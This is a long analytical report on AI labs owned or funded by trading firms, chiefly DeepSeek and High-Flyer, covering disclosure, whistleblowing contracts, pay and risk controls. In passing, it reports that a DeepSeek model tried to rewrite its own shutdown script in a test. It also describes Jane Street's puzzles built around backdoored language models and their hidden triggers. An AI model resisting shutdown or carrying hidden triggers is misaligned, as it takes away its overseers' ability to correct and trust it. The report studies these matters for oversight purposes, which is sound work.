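A trading firm has good commercial reasons to hide how a strategy works, how well it performs and what has gone wrong with it. Even if rivals learn only the size of the profit, they know there is something worth looking for. For general-purpose models, secrecy about methods can help safety by slowing down anyone who would misuse them. Secrecy about capabilities gives governments and security teams less time to prepare, and secrecy about accidents makes other labs more likely to repeat them. From a safety point of view, a lab might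 reasonably hide its methods and publish the rest. Anthropic comes fairly close to this, since it keeps its model weights private but publishes long reports on each model's dangerous abilities.

DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes papers that explain its methods in enough detail for other labs to copy them. One example is multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about the text it has already processed. According to Yu, this cuts the memory needed to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design takes. Because DeepSeek also publishes weights, outsiders can test its models for abilities that the lab never mentioned.

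DeepSeek has disclosed much less about its data and safety work. The V3 paper gives the amount of training text but not its sources. For years DeepSeek also said little about how it checked its models for dangerous abilities. In September 2025, the journal *Nature* published a version of the R1 paper, and DeepSeek added some detail on data and safety at the reviewers' request. This is some evidence that outsiders can get the lab to disclose more than it volunteers when they have something to offer, in this case publication in a prestigious journal.

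Outsiders can still find some of the risks. In November 2026 the research group Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in a test. But outside testers start only after the weights are public and can't be recalled, and they cannot see what happened during training.

Trading firms publish no weights, technical descriptions or test scores for their market models, and outsiders see at most the profits of the whole firm. This secrecy is a minor problem while the models only forecast prices. It would be a bigger problem if a firm trained a general-purpose model for internal use, because the same contracts and access rules would cover that model, and nobody outside the firm would have a reason to ask about it.

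### Does a secretive parent make a secretive lab?

A trading firm's lab has reasons to be as secretive as its parent. Its founders have spent years in a business where a discovery loses its value once it gets out, and they bring their staff and habits with them. As long as trading profits pay for the research, the lab also doesn't need to publish to impress investors or customers.

DeepSeek is the best available test, because all of this applied to it until June 2026. Yet it published its models from the start, and Liang had announced the plan before it had one to publish. In May 2023 he told 于 that DeepSeek could share most of its training results. He wanted even makers of small apps to have cheap access to large models, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology. He also saw a commercial reason for openness, because the big companies might tie their models to their own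 platforms.

In July 2024 the same reporter, whose English name is Lily Yu, pressed Liang on why a business would give away innovations that rivals could copy. Liang answered that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing this fast, and that even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate. It lost nothing by publishing, he said, and researchers took pride in seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Asked whether DeepSeek would follow OpenAI and the French lab Mistral in moving away from open source, he said, "We will not change to closed source."

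A trading firm can reasonably keep its strategies secret while its lab publishes models, because copying does different damage to each. A trading pattern starts to disappear once a second firm trades on it, whereas a copied model works as well as before and its owner loses only the power to charge a high price for it. DeepSeek could afford that loss because High-Flyer was paying for the research, and Liang said the lab set its prices only slightly above cost. High-Flyer's funding may therefore have made DeepSeek more open, since the lab didn't need to make money from the models it gave away.

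Liang's account may not be fully reliable, because he was trying to hire researchers at the time and openness appeals to them. Still, DeepSeek has mostly done what he said it would.

It is harder to tell how much DeepSeek's trading parent had to do with its openness. Like DeepSeek, Ubiquant's IQuestLab has published its weights, so both well-known general-purpose labs from trading firms have been open about their models. But both are Chinese, and so are Alibaba and Moonshot, which publish weights without a trading parent. DeepSeek might have been just as open with ordinary investors. Its example does show that a lab run by traders won't necessarily hide its methods.

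That is only limited reassurance, because Liang's reasons apply mainly to methods and models. Researchers can win admiration by publishing a clever design, and developers will build on free weights. Publishing a list of training data is more likely to attract copyright claims, and accident reports attract few engineers to a lab. The introduction to the English translation of Yu's interview notes that DeepSeek's mission statement, which is about exploring AGI with curiosity, doesn't mention safety.

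### DeepSeek's openness since the investors arrived

In June 2026, DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in its first outside funding round, but Liang put in enough of the money to keep control (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In October, it raised nearly $16 billion in a round that brought in powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

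DeepSeek kept publishing. Brand and Lambert's October survey of open releases, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026), opens with a new DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017. On 20 October DeepSeek also open-sourced DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026).

Then, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a risk policy that could lead it to withhold the weights of its most capable models. Until then, Liang's promise had come with no safety conditions. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the fullest account in English. Under the policy, a model that DeepSeek has approved for its website needs a separate approval before anyone can download it, because the filters DeepSeek can apply to dangerous requests on its own servers don't come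 with the weights. The lab will therefore test each release candidate without them.

The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, and puts it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
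|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same approval, plus documented evidence of a safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

A model that is mediocre overall can therefore still be placed in L3 if it is unusually good at one thing, such as breaking into computers. This is sensible, because an attacker needs only that one skill.

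One weakness of these comparisons is that a model's tier can fall when competitors improve, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model in L3 for cyberattacks and holds back the weights. If another lab publishes a stronger one a year later, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. There is a case for releasing it then, because attackers could already download something better. But if every lab reasons this way, the least cautious lab determines how dangerous a model the others will release.

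Outsiders will also find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. DeepSeek promises to issue a statement with each future model that lists the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing the model. However, the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek does not commit to releasing its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will record that evidence internally. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams, including management, safety, law and product, and can invite outside experts when it sees a need.

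DeepSeek now tells the public more about risks than it used to, and it may soon share less of its best work. There is no direct evidence that the new investors asked for the policy, though it came within six months of their arrival. Liang kept control, and other pressures were growing. Concordia's shutdown test had come out about a week before the policy. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed requiring government approval before companies share frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert expect open-source technology to get that approval automatically. As of 5 December, DeepSeek had not announced that it was withholding any model under the policy.

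### What a worried employee may say

When a lab does not disclose its risks, the public may depend on an employee to reveal them. Contracts in the trading industry can make that very expensive for the employee, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showed in a 2023 case against the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. The case did not involve the scientific lab D. E. Shaw Research.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), from 2011 to 2019 the firm required new employees to promise not to give confidential information to anyone outside it unless the firm authorised it or the law required it. Confidential information included anything they learned at work that could reasonably be expected to harm the firm if outsiders found out. The promise had no exception for employees who chose to report a possible crime to the SEC.

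The other obstacle applied to employees who were leaving. Until June 2023, the firm required about 400 departing employees to sign a statement that they had not filed a complaint against it with any government agency. If they refused, they lost deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Anyone who had already filed a complaint therefore had to lie or give up the money. The rule most affected managing directors and people with non-compete clauses, who tended to know the most.

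D. E. Shaw told all its staff by email in 2017 that they were free to speak to regulators, but it left the employment contract unchanged for another two years and the leaving statement for another six. The SEC found that the contracts had at first discouraged at least one former employee from talking to the agency. Reassuring company policies may not be enough, since someone with a lot of money at stake will probably go by the document they signed.

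The firm paid a $10 million penalty and accepted a formal censure and an order not to break the rule again, without admitting or denying the findings. It had already rewritten the contract so that employees could give any government agency confidential information about possible violations of law without telling the firm. It added similar wording to the leaving statement and began telling former staff in writing that they could contact the SEC. The penalty was modest for a firm that managed about $109 billion, and a handful of departing senior employees may together have had at least as much at stake.

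A researcher at a trading firm might discover that the firm's internal general-purpose model can break into other companies' networks, and the managers might decide to keep running it. Under D. E. Shaw's old terms, the discovery would almost certainly count as confidential, because disclosing it would damage the firm. Jane Street's agreement with Schadewald was broad enough to cover it too.

The SEC's rule would not help the researcher much. It protects people who contact the SEC about possible violations of securities law, and owning a dangerous model does not violate securities law. The researcher might have a case if the firm had lied to its investors about the model, but a firm that trades only its owners' money may have no outside investors. D. E. Shaw's new contract is broader than the rule because it covers every agency and every kind of law. Even so, it would not clearly protect a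 warning about something dangerous but legal, or let the researcher speak to a journalist or another lab. Some newer laws protect AI staff more directly, but they don't cover every firm or every danger.

Trading firms are not the only companies that discourage staff from speaking out. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and its paperwork said that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. But many people outside OpenAI use its models and can notice when something is wrong. If a trading firm kept a model to itself, perhaps a few dozen people would know about it, and the firm could easily work out who had talked.

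## How trading firms and AI labs compete for the same people

A machine-learning researcher who lost a job for talking would normally have little trouble finding another, because trading firms and AI companies want the same people. In October 2026, recruiters estimated that trading firms commonly pay a new PhD in the field $450,000 to $650,000 in the first year, and sometimes as much as $800,000, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*.

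Pay on this scale could make a lab safer or less safe. Someone who earns mostly cash has no shares that rise when the company launches a product early, so they may be more willing to wait. But high pay also gives employees a lot to lose if they criticise their employer in public.

### Why the skills overlap

Trading firms and AI labs train models in very similar ways, so both need people who can write fast code for thousands of chips and tell a real improvement from a lucky result. Karysca Gill of the recruitment firm Selby Jennings told Hedge Fund Alpha that AI labs look for PhDs with a strong background in computer science, mathematics and physics. They want experienced quants, the researchers who build trading models, to know statistics, probability and linear algebra.

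Trading firms recruit AI researchers at conferences. Ten of the 16 top-tier sponsors listed by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, are trading firms or quantitative funds, alongside Google and OpenAI. In *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, Jane Street describes itself to researchers as "a research lab with a trading desk attached to it". METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and MATS, which trains safety researchers, appear lower on the sponsor list. These non-profits recruit from the same pool with much less money.

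### Cash now or shares that might grow

Trading firms pay the most for junior engineers. In an eFinancialCareers ranking of engineers' pay, Hudson River Trading paid the most for the most junior jobs, an average of $400,000, ahead of Jane Street at $350,000 and OpenAI at $300,000. Anthropic paid the most for mid-level and senior engineers, at $540,000 and $746,000. Trading firms also recruit students through well-paid internships. Fore (2026) reported in *One Wall Street firm is paying its Gen Z interns* that Susquehanna is offering master's and PhD interns $86,000 for ten weeks in 2027.

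The ranking covers only engineers, and other staff at trading firms can earn far more. Jane Street paid out $9.38 billion for 2025, or a mean of $2.68 million per employee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). A few very large bonuses may account for much of that mean. AI companies have also made some very large offers. Fore mentions a reported package of more than $100 million from Meta for Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

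The form of the pay also matters. A cash bonus is worth the same whatever happens to the employer, but AI companies usually pay partly in shares, or in options to buy shares later at a fixed price, which can become worth nothing or a great deal. If an employee had received $200,000 of Anthropic shares at the price Jane Street paid in 2024, those shares would have been worth about $10 million by May 2026. Few cash bonuses can match that, which helps explain why some quants leave for jobs that pay less at first.

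### Who has moved

AI companies have recruited quants openly. In June 2025 Anthropic invited about 150 of them to a Manhattan rooftop bar, where former hedge fund researchers encouraged them to apply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Quants Earning Over $300,000 a Year Are Tempted by AI Startups* (2025). Hedgeweek reports that Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI and that researchers from the quantitative fund Two Sigma have joined Anthropic.

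People also move from AI labs to trading firms. Former Google DeepMind scientists have gone to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, and the hedge fund Citadel, a separate firm, is now looking for recruits at DeepMind, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push*. Iain Dunning, who heads AI at Hudson River Trading, said in June that AI labs had become less of a threat because they have "become big tech", according to McMurray's *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research left*. Dunning had an interest in saying so, since he was recruiting for a competitor. The G-Research junior partner had just left for a physics-modelling startup that had 16 people earlier in the year.

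These reports cover individuals and small groups, so we can't tell from them which industry is gaining more people. They do show that a trading firm could hire staff who have worked on frontier models. Outsiders would learn of such hires mainly through job announcements.

### What the academic programmes pay for

Several trading firms now fund university research, partly to meet promising students before other employers do. G-Research, a London quantitative firm, has funded 36 researchers through ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning scientists, and supports 43 PhD students at eight British universities. Qube Research & Technologies launched QRT Labs in 2026 to sponsor more than 70 PhD students and postdocs. Jump Trading has expanded its academic partnerships to help it recruit.

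Capital Fund Management (CFM), a Paris firm with about $35 billion under management, has set up its own machine-learning lab. Researchers there can pursue longer-term academic questions without having to produce trading signals straight away, though CFM hopes to use their findings in its investment strategies eventually.

It is unclear how much of this work concerns AI safety. QRT Labs describes its subject as the mathematical and computational foundations of "AI, decision-making and complex systems", according to eFinancialCareers' *Now hedge fund Qube Research and Technologies is building out a "lab" too*. That could include safety, but the description doesn't name it. Hedgeweek's account of the G-Research, CFM and Jump programmes gives their size and purpose but doesn't list research topics.

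### Jane Street's puzzles

Jane Street's public work includes a project much closer to safety research. In early 2025, the firm published a neural network with all its parameters and asked readers to work out what the network did. Solvers had to use mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a network calculates by studying its internal numbers. Safety researchers use the same approach to look for dangerous knowledge or goals that a model's answers don't reveal.

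Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* follows a university student called Alex through the puzzle. The network's output was 0 for almost any phrase he typed. He began with the last layers, which compared 16 calculated numbers, v, with 16 stored numbers, x. For each pair, the network computed

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With whole numbers, this gives 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. The network added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so its output was 1 only if every pair matched.

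Alex then had to find out where v came from. He simplified the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but his solving software still couldn't finish. Eventually he noticed that the pattern of layer sizes repeated 32 times. This suggested a hash function, a calculation that scrambles text and is very hard to reverse, and tests showed it was a common one called MD5. He tried pairs of English words until one pair produced the stored numbers. It helped that a person had designed the network by hand, because trained networks rarely contain such regular patterns.

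For its next puzzle, Jane Street shuffled the 96 layers of a trained network and asked readers to put them back in order. There were about 10¹²² possible arrangements. Park (2026) recovered the right one in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, using traces that training leaves in layers that belong together.

In February 2026 Jane Street set a harder problem, using three language models with backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until someone enters a particular trigger, so it can pass any safety test that doesn't include the trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that an entrant found all three were versions of DeepSeek-V3. Altering them apparently took 20,000 GPU hours, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. The 4,032 chips in Jane Street's Texas data centre could do that work in about five hours.

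Most entrants in Jane Street's puzzle challenge failed, even though they had the complete weights and knew there was something to find. About 15 found the trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, in a small warm-up model. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, which cites an update from the firm, three entrants fully solved one of the large models and nobody fully solved the other two. Publishing weights, as DeepSeek does, therefore lets outsiders search a model for hidden behaviour but gives little assurance that they will find it.

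Jane Street uses the puzzles for recruiting, and it says its researchers sometimes face the same problem when interpreting their own complex models. A firm has an obvious reason to understand a model before trusting it with money. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) reports that Barclays, a bank, also uses interpretability to monitor AI. The techniques may carry over to safety, but understanding a model's price forecasts doesn't show whether a general-purpose model would deceive its users.

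### DeepSeek's graduates and the people who left

DeepSeek built its early models with young researchers. Liang said in his 2024 interview that they were new graduates of top Chinese universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. High-Flyer had hired similarly, preferring ability to experience.

The lab has also been unusually relaxed for a Chinese technology company. 投资界 reported in *DeepSeek无人创业* in November 2026 that its research staff had only two levels, Liang and everyone else, with no overtime and no formal performance targets. Liang reasoned that few people can do more than six to eight hours of good work a day, and that tired researchers waste computing power on bad ideas.

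Several well-known researchers still left for larger or better-established companies. 投资界 lists these four:

| Researcher | When they joined | New employer |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | November 2025 | Xiaomi, to lead its MiMo AI lab |
| Wang Bingxuan | Late 2025 | Tencent's Hunyuan model team |
| Ruan Chong | January 2026 | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company, as chief scientist |
| Guo Daya | April 2026 | ByteDance's Seed lab, as one of the leaders of its agent work |

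投资界 judged turnover among DeepSeek's core researchers to be fairly low, based on the names on the company's papers. ByteDance's Seed lab, which has a much larger staff than DeepSeek, lost nearly 70 technical specialists in a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The same article puts the top annual pay packages in China at 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million.

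Reports of departures became rare after DeepSeek's first funding round. Important and long-serving employees now have options in a company worth more than 500 billion yuan, and Liang told investors that keeping the team together was a core interest he could not compromise on. An investor that poached his staff, or urged them to start companies, would damage its own investment.

DeepSeek is now hiring more experienced people too. In June it said it would at least double every department, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). In September it advertised about 150 jobs for engineers with two to ten years' experience, none of them in research (Tao, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, 2026). Cui Tianyi, who heads the team behind those advertisements, spent nearly nine years at the trading firm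 Jane Street and four at another he co-founded (Chow, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*, 2026). His team builds the software that lets a model use tools and act on its own.

### Whether cash makes researchers more patient

Suppose a researcher holds $2 million of shares in an AI company, and launching a model this quarter instead of next would raise the company's value by 5%. The earlier launch would make the researcher's shares worth $100,000 more. A colleague with a fixed salary would gain nothing from it, and could more easily argue for another month of testing.

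That argument is sound but incomplete, because trading firms don't pay fixed salaries. Their bonuses depend heavily on profits, so a researcher whose market model starts trading in January instead of July may well earn more that year. Employees paid in cash also lose less than those paid in shares if an accident ruins the company, because the shares become worthless but past bonuses are theirs to keep.

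Jane Street seems to pay employees partly in restricted stock, which they receive over several years, and some staff may invest in the firm's own funds, according to eFinancialCareers' *When you earn $2.7m at Jane Street*. Part of this is inferred from a job advertisement, since the firm does not explain its pay. If staff share in the firm's investments, some of them gain when Anthropic's value rises.

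DeepSeek before 2026 is the best example supporting the argument. It had no outside investors waiting for it to go public, and it took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, although it released smaller updates in between. But Liang set that pace, so the evidence fits a patient owner at least as well as patient employees. A shortage of advanced chips may also have slowed the lab.

### Whether well-paid staff can object

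Employees have sometimes changed what an AI company does. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. In 2024, former OpenAI employees helped expose the company's exit agreements, and OpenAI released people from them.

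Staff do not always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. They may also have thought the board was wrong, so it is unclear from this episode how much the shares mattered.

A large salary doesn't necessarily keep people quiet, because someone who has earned $2 million in cash can afford to resign, and a shortage of researchers makes the next job easier to find. Money that the employer can still take away is a stronger reason for silence. OpenAI could take away shares that staff had already earned, and D. E. Shaw could take away deferred pay. A trading firm that pays cash straight away may therefore leave its staff freer to speak than an AI company that pays in shares, at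 least once they have left, but not if the trading firm also pays in deferred stock.

Confidentiality agreements remain a problem however the firm pays its researchers, though the evidence from D. E. Shaw is about securities complaints, not warnings about AI. Other employers with secrets to protect may also be less keen to hire a researcher who has broken an agreement. Resigning without giving a reason is much safer, but then the public learns only that the researcher has changed jobs.

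DeepSeek's new options give senior staff more to lose just as the company is growing fastest. 投资界 reports that the company hopes to list on Shanghai's STAR Market as early as 2027. Employees will probably find it hard to sell their shares before then, and a public warning about a dangerous model could delay the listing.

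## Risk controls in trading and whether they carry over to AI

People who move from a trading firm to an AI lab have usually worked with software that could ruin their employer within hours. That experience is probably the best reason to hope that being owned by a trading firm makes a lab safer. A market maker's programs send huge numbers of orders that nobody approves individually, so the firm has to limit what a faulty program can do and be able to stop it quickly. An AI lab whose models write code and act on the internet has a similar problem and less experience with it.

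### How a firm contains a faulty program

A position limit caps how much a program, a trader or the whole firm may hold. If the limit is 50,000 shares and a program already has 48,000, it can buy only 2,000 more. A good limit also counts orders that have gone out but not yet traded, since they might all trade at once.

Pre-trade checks examine each order before it leaves the firm. Suppose a program should buy 1,000 shares at $50, but a bug makes it order a million shares, worth $50 million. If the firm caps each order at $1 million, its software rejects this one. The cap would not stop a program that sent the correct $50,000 order a thousand times, so firms also look for duplicates, limit the number of messages a program can send, and switch it off after a set number of repeated trades. The program then stays off until a named person turns it back on.

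Firms introduce new programs in stages. They first test a program in simulated markets, often using data from past crashes, then let it make very small real trades and raise its limits if it works as intended. Staff and automatic alarms monitor its positions and losses while it runs. If something goes wrong, a kill switch cancels every order that has not yet traded. It can't reverse completed trades, so a firm that reacts late still owns whatever the program bought.

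### What the financial rules require

The main American rule is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers and dealers that trade directly on exchanges. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a firm's systems to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that look mistaken or duplicated. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule lets each firm choose its thresholds and does not specifically require a staged rollout or a kill switch.

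European rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires firms to test trading programs away from the live system and set limits before using them. Someone chosen by senior management must approve each launch or major update, and the firm must record who made each important change and who approved it. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately. While a program trades, both the responsible trader and risk staff who don't report to that trader must monitor it, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem. Every year the firm must test its systems with twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months.

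Most firms seem to take these duties seriously, but some carry them out better than others. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and introduced programs gradually, but some ran crude simulations, and some had compliance staff who didn't understand the programs well enough to challenge them. In the United States, *Market Access Rule*, a summary of findings by the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, lists firms that could not justify their thresholds or had left some kinds of order out of their checks. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued new guidance in February because national supervisors had been treating pre-trade controls and testing differently from one another.

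None of these rules covers High-Flyer or Ubiquant when they trade in China. China's rules on program trading, which also require limits and protection against errors, took effect in October 2024, more than a year after High-Flyer founded DeepSeek.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which then handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a feature it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

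Knight's order router split large customer orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the large one was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg, if switched on, would keep sending orders even after the large one was complete.

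In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. Its engineers reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, intending to replace the old code with the new. They installed the new software in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the installation, and Knight didn't require a second person to do so.

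The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". They received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg, which sent out millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares.

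Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit. While the router was still trading, engineers looked for the fault and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which brought Power Peg back on those as well.

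By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Together these positions were more than 3,000 times the account's limit. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it, had no automatic firm-wide limit, and had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. A second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight, which had by then merged with its rival GETCO, paid $12 million in the first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

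Knight had position limits, monitoring and a staged rollout, but they were badly connected or gave no useful information. For example, the rollout probably revealed nothing because the orders that would use the new code did not begin until 1 August.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011, one of its desks accidentally traded on test data left over from a disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist but didn't check whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

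### Two Sigma's four-year delay

An SEC order of January 2025 describes a slower failure at the quantitative fund Two Sigma. By March 2019, employees had recognised that some researchers could alter models already in use. These researchers could edit the database that stored the models' settings without anyone's approval. Two Sigma did not deal with the weakness until August 2023.

Meanwhile, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments for clients that it otherwise would not have made. The order doesn't name the employee, but the details match the SEC's September 2025 complaint against Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma researcher. The SEC alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to earn millions of dollars in extra pay (FX News Group, *SEC charges quantitative model developer with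 defrauding Two Sigma*, 2025).

Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out and agreed to $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. (The SEC also objected to its exit agreements, as it had to D. E. Shaw's.)

Knight's mistake was obvious within minutes and lost Knight itself a great deal of money. The changes at Two Sigma went on for 21 months, did no visible damage on any one day, and hurt clients first, so a limit on daily losses would have helped little. Two Sigma needed to restrict access to the database, and it had known about that weakness for more than two years before the changes began.

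Two Sigma also had trouble making decisions at the top. Its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, each control about half the firm. They have disagreed for years over staffing, pay and senior appointments, and have taken at least four disputes to arbitration, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma explores stake sale amid founders’ governance dispute*. In 2023 the firm told regulators that the tension was a material risk to its business.

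Both men stepped down as co-chief executives in 2024 and appointed representatives to a two-person management committee, which also deadlocked. Siegel's first representative, Scott Hoffman, resigned in March 2026, and the next, Seth Platt, plans to leave once Siegel finds a replacement, according to *Two Sigma Halted Fundraising at Its Real Estate Unit* (2026). As of late October, Two Sigma was in early talks to sell a minority stake to an outside investor who could break ties. A sale could take 12 to 18 months.

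The SEC's order attributes the slow repair of the database to missing policies and poor supervision, not to the dispute. The dispute does show that a firm can be excellent at measuring market risk and still be unable to settle who is in charge. It has not driven clients away. Two Sigma's assets have reached a record of about $85 billion, and one of its main funds gained 16% in the first nine months of 2026.

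### Why the controls may not transfer

Most trading controls have an obvious equivalent for a general-purpose model, but each works less well there.

| Trading control | Nearest equivalent for AI | Why it works less well |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | Cap on the money, accounts or computers a model can use | No single number measures the possible harm |
| Pre-trade check | Filter on dangerous requests and answers | A harmful request can look like ordinary chemistry or coding |
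| Staged rollout | Release to a few users first | A small group may not include anyone who misuses the model |
| Live monitoring | Review of what the model is doing | The harm may happen elsewhere, months later |
| Kill switch | Withdrawal of the model | Nobody can recall published weights, including DeepSeek's and IQuestLab's |

The most basic difficulty in applying trading risk limits to AI is measurement. A trading firm can set a loss limit of $5 million because it knows its gains and losses from moment to moment, and it can judge from frequent small losses whether the limit is sensible. An AI lab can't continuously measure how much its model has helped someone plan an attack. It can measure test scores, but it has to guess how they relate to harm, and it can't allow small-scale harm in order to find out.

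A trading firm also has a stronger financial reason to prevent its own losses than to prevent harm to others. Suppose a safeguard would remove a probability p of an accident that does harm H. If the firm has capital K and would have to pay for the harm with probability q, the safeguard saves its owners, on average,

p × q × min(H, K),

because they can't lose more than the firm has. Take a firm with $5 billion in capital and a safeguard that costs $20 million and removes a 1% chance of disaster. If the disaster is a trading loss that would wipe out the firm, q is 1 and the safeguard saves the owners $50 million on average, so they should buy it. If it is an AI accident that would do $100 billion of damage to other people, and there is a one in four chance that a court would make the firm pay, the saving is only $12.5 million. Owners who cared only about money would refuse, although the safeguard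 would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm.

Many owners care about more than money, and trading accidents can hurt outsiders too. Knight's orders helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other traders paid too much or sold for too little. Regulators wrote the Market Access Rule partly to protect such people, which suggests they did not trust firms' self-interest to be enough even in trading. The FCA found a similar gap at some firms, which focused their testing on whether a program worked properly and looked more thoroughly at whether it might abuse the market only after it had traded.

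The financial rules would not fill that gap for an AI lab. The Market Access Rule covers access to securities markets, and the main European testing requirements cover only programs that lead to trades. Neither would require a trading firm to test whether its general-purpose model could break into another company's computers. Any such duty would have to come from other laws, including the newer ones written for AI.

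### Whether the habits transfer

A defender of the trading firms could accept all of this and still argue that the firms' habits are valuable. A firm that has learned from Knight will delete old code, keep a record of changes, have a second person check each new installation and decide in advance who can shut a system down, and none of these practices depends on measuring harm in dollars.

These habits could help with some AI accidents that resemble Knight's. In 2019 OpenAI researchers reported that a coding error had reversed the score they were using to train a language model, so it learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked lowest. The team was asleep and found out only when training had finished. An automatic alarm and someone with the authority to stop the run would probably have limited the mistake, as they would have at Knight.

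Even so, people don't always carry their habits into a new field. Quantitative researchers learn early to avoid look-ahead bias, which means testing a trading strategy with information that was not available at the time. A strategy tested with the next day's prices will look brilliant and then lose money. IQuestLab, Ubiquant's AI group, made essentially this mistake with its first SWE-bench score. The fund's trading researchers would surely recognise the error in a test of a trading strategy, but the AI group missed it before publishing. This is only one case, and the group did correct the score afterwards, which is good practice.

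It is unclear whether any incubated lab has formally adopted its parent's risk controls. The paper on High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer 2 cluster documents years of joint engineering with DeepSeek, including a year-long log of hardware errors, but that work kept the machines running and did not address what the models might do. DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy, which requires separate approval before publishing weights, looks a little like a trading firm's procedure for launching a trading program. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies with similar approval steps by the end of 2023, and DeepSeek is at least as likely to have drawn on those. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement where a trading firm would normally set a numerical limit. Stronger evidence that controls had carried over would be an incident review that applied High-Flyer's methods to a model, or a risk manager who had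 moved from High-Flyer to DeepSeek with the power to stop a release.

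## Paying for AI research out of trading profits

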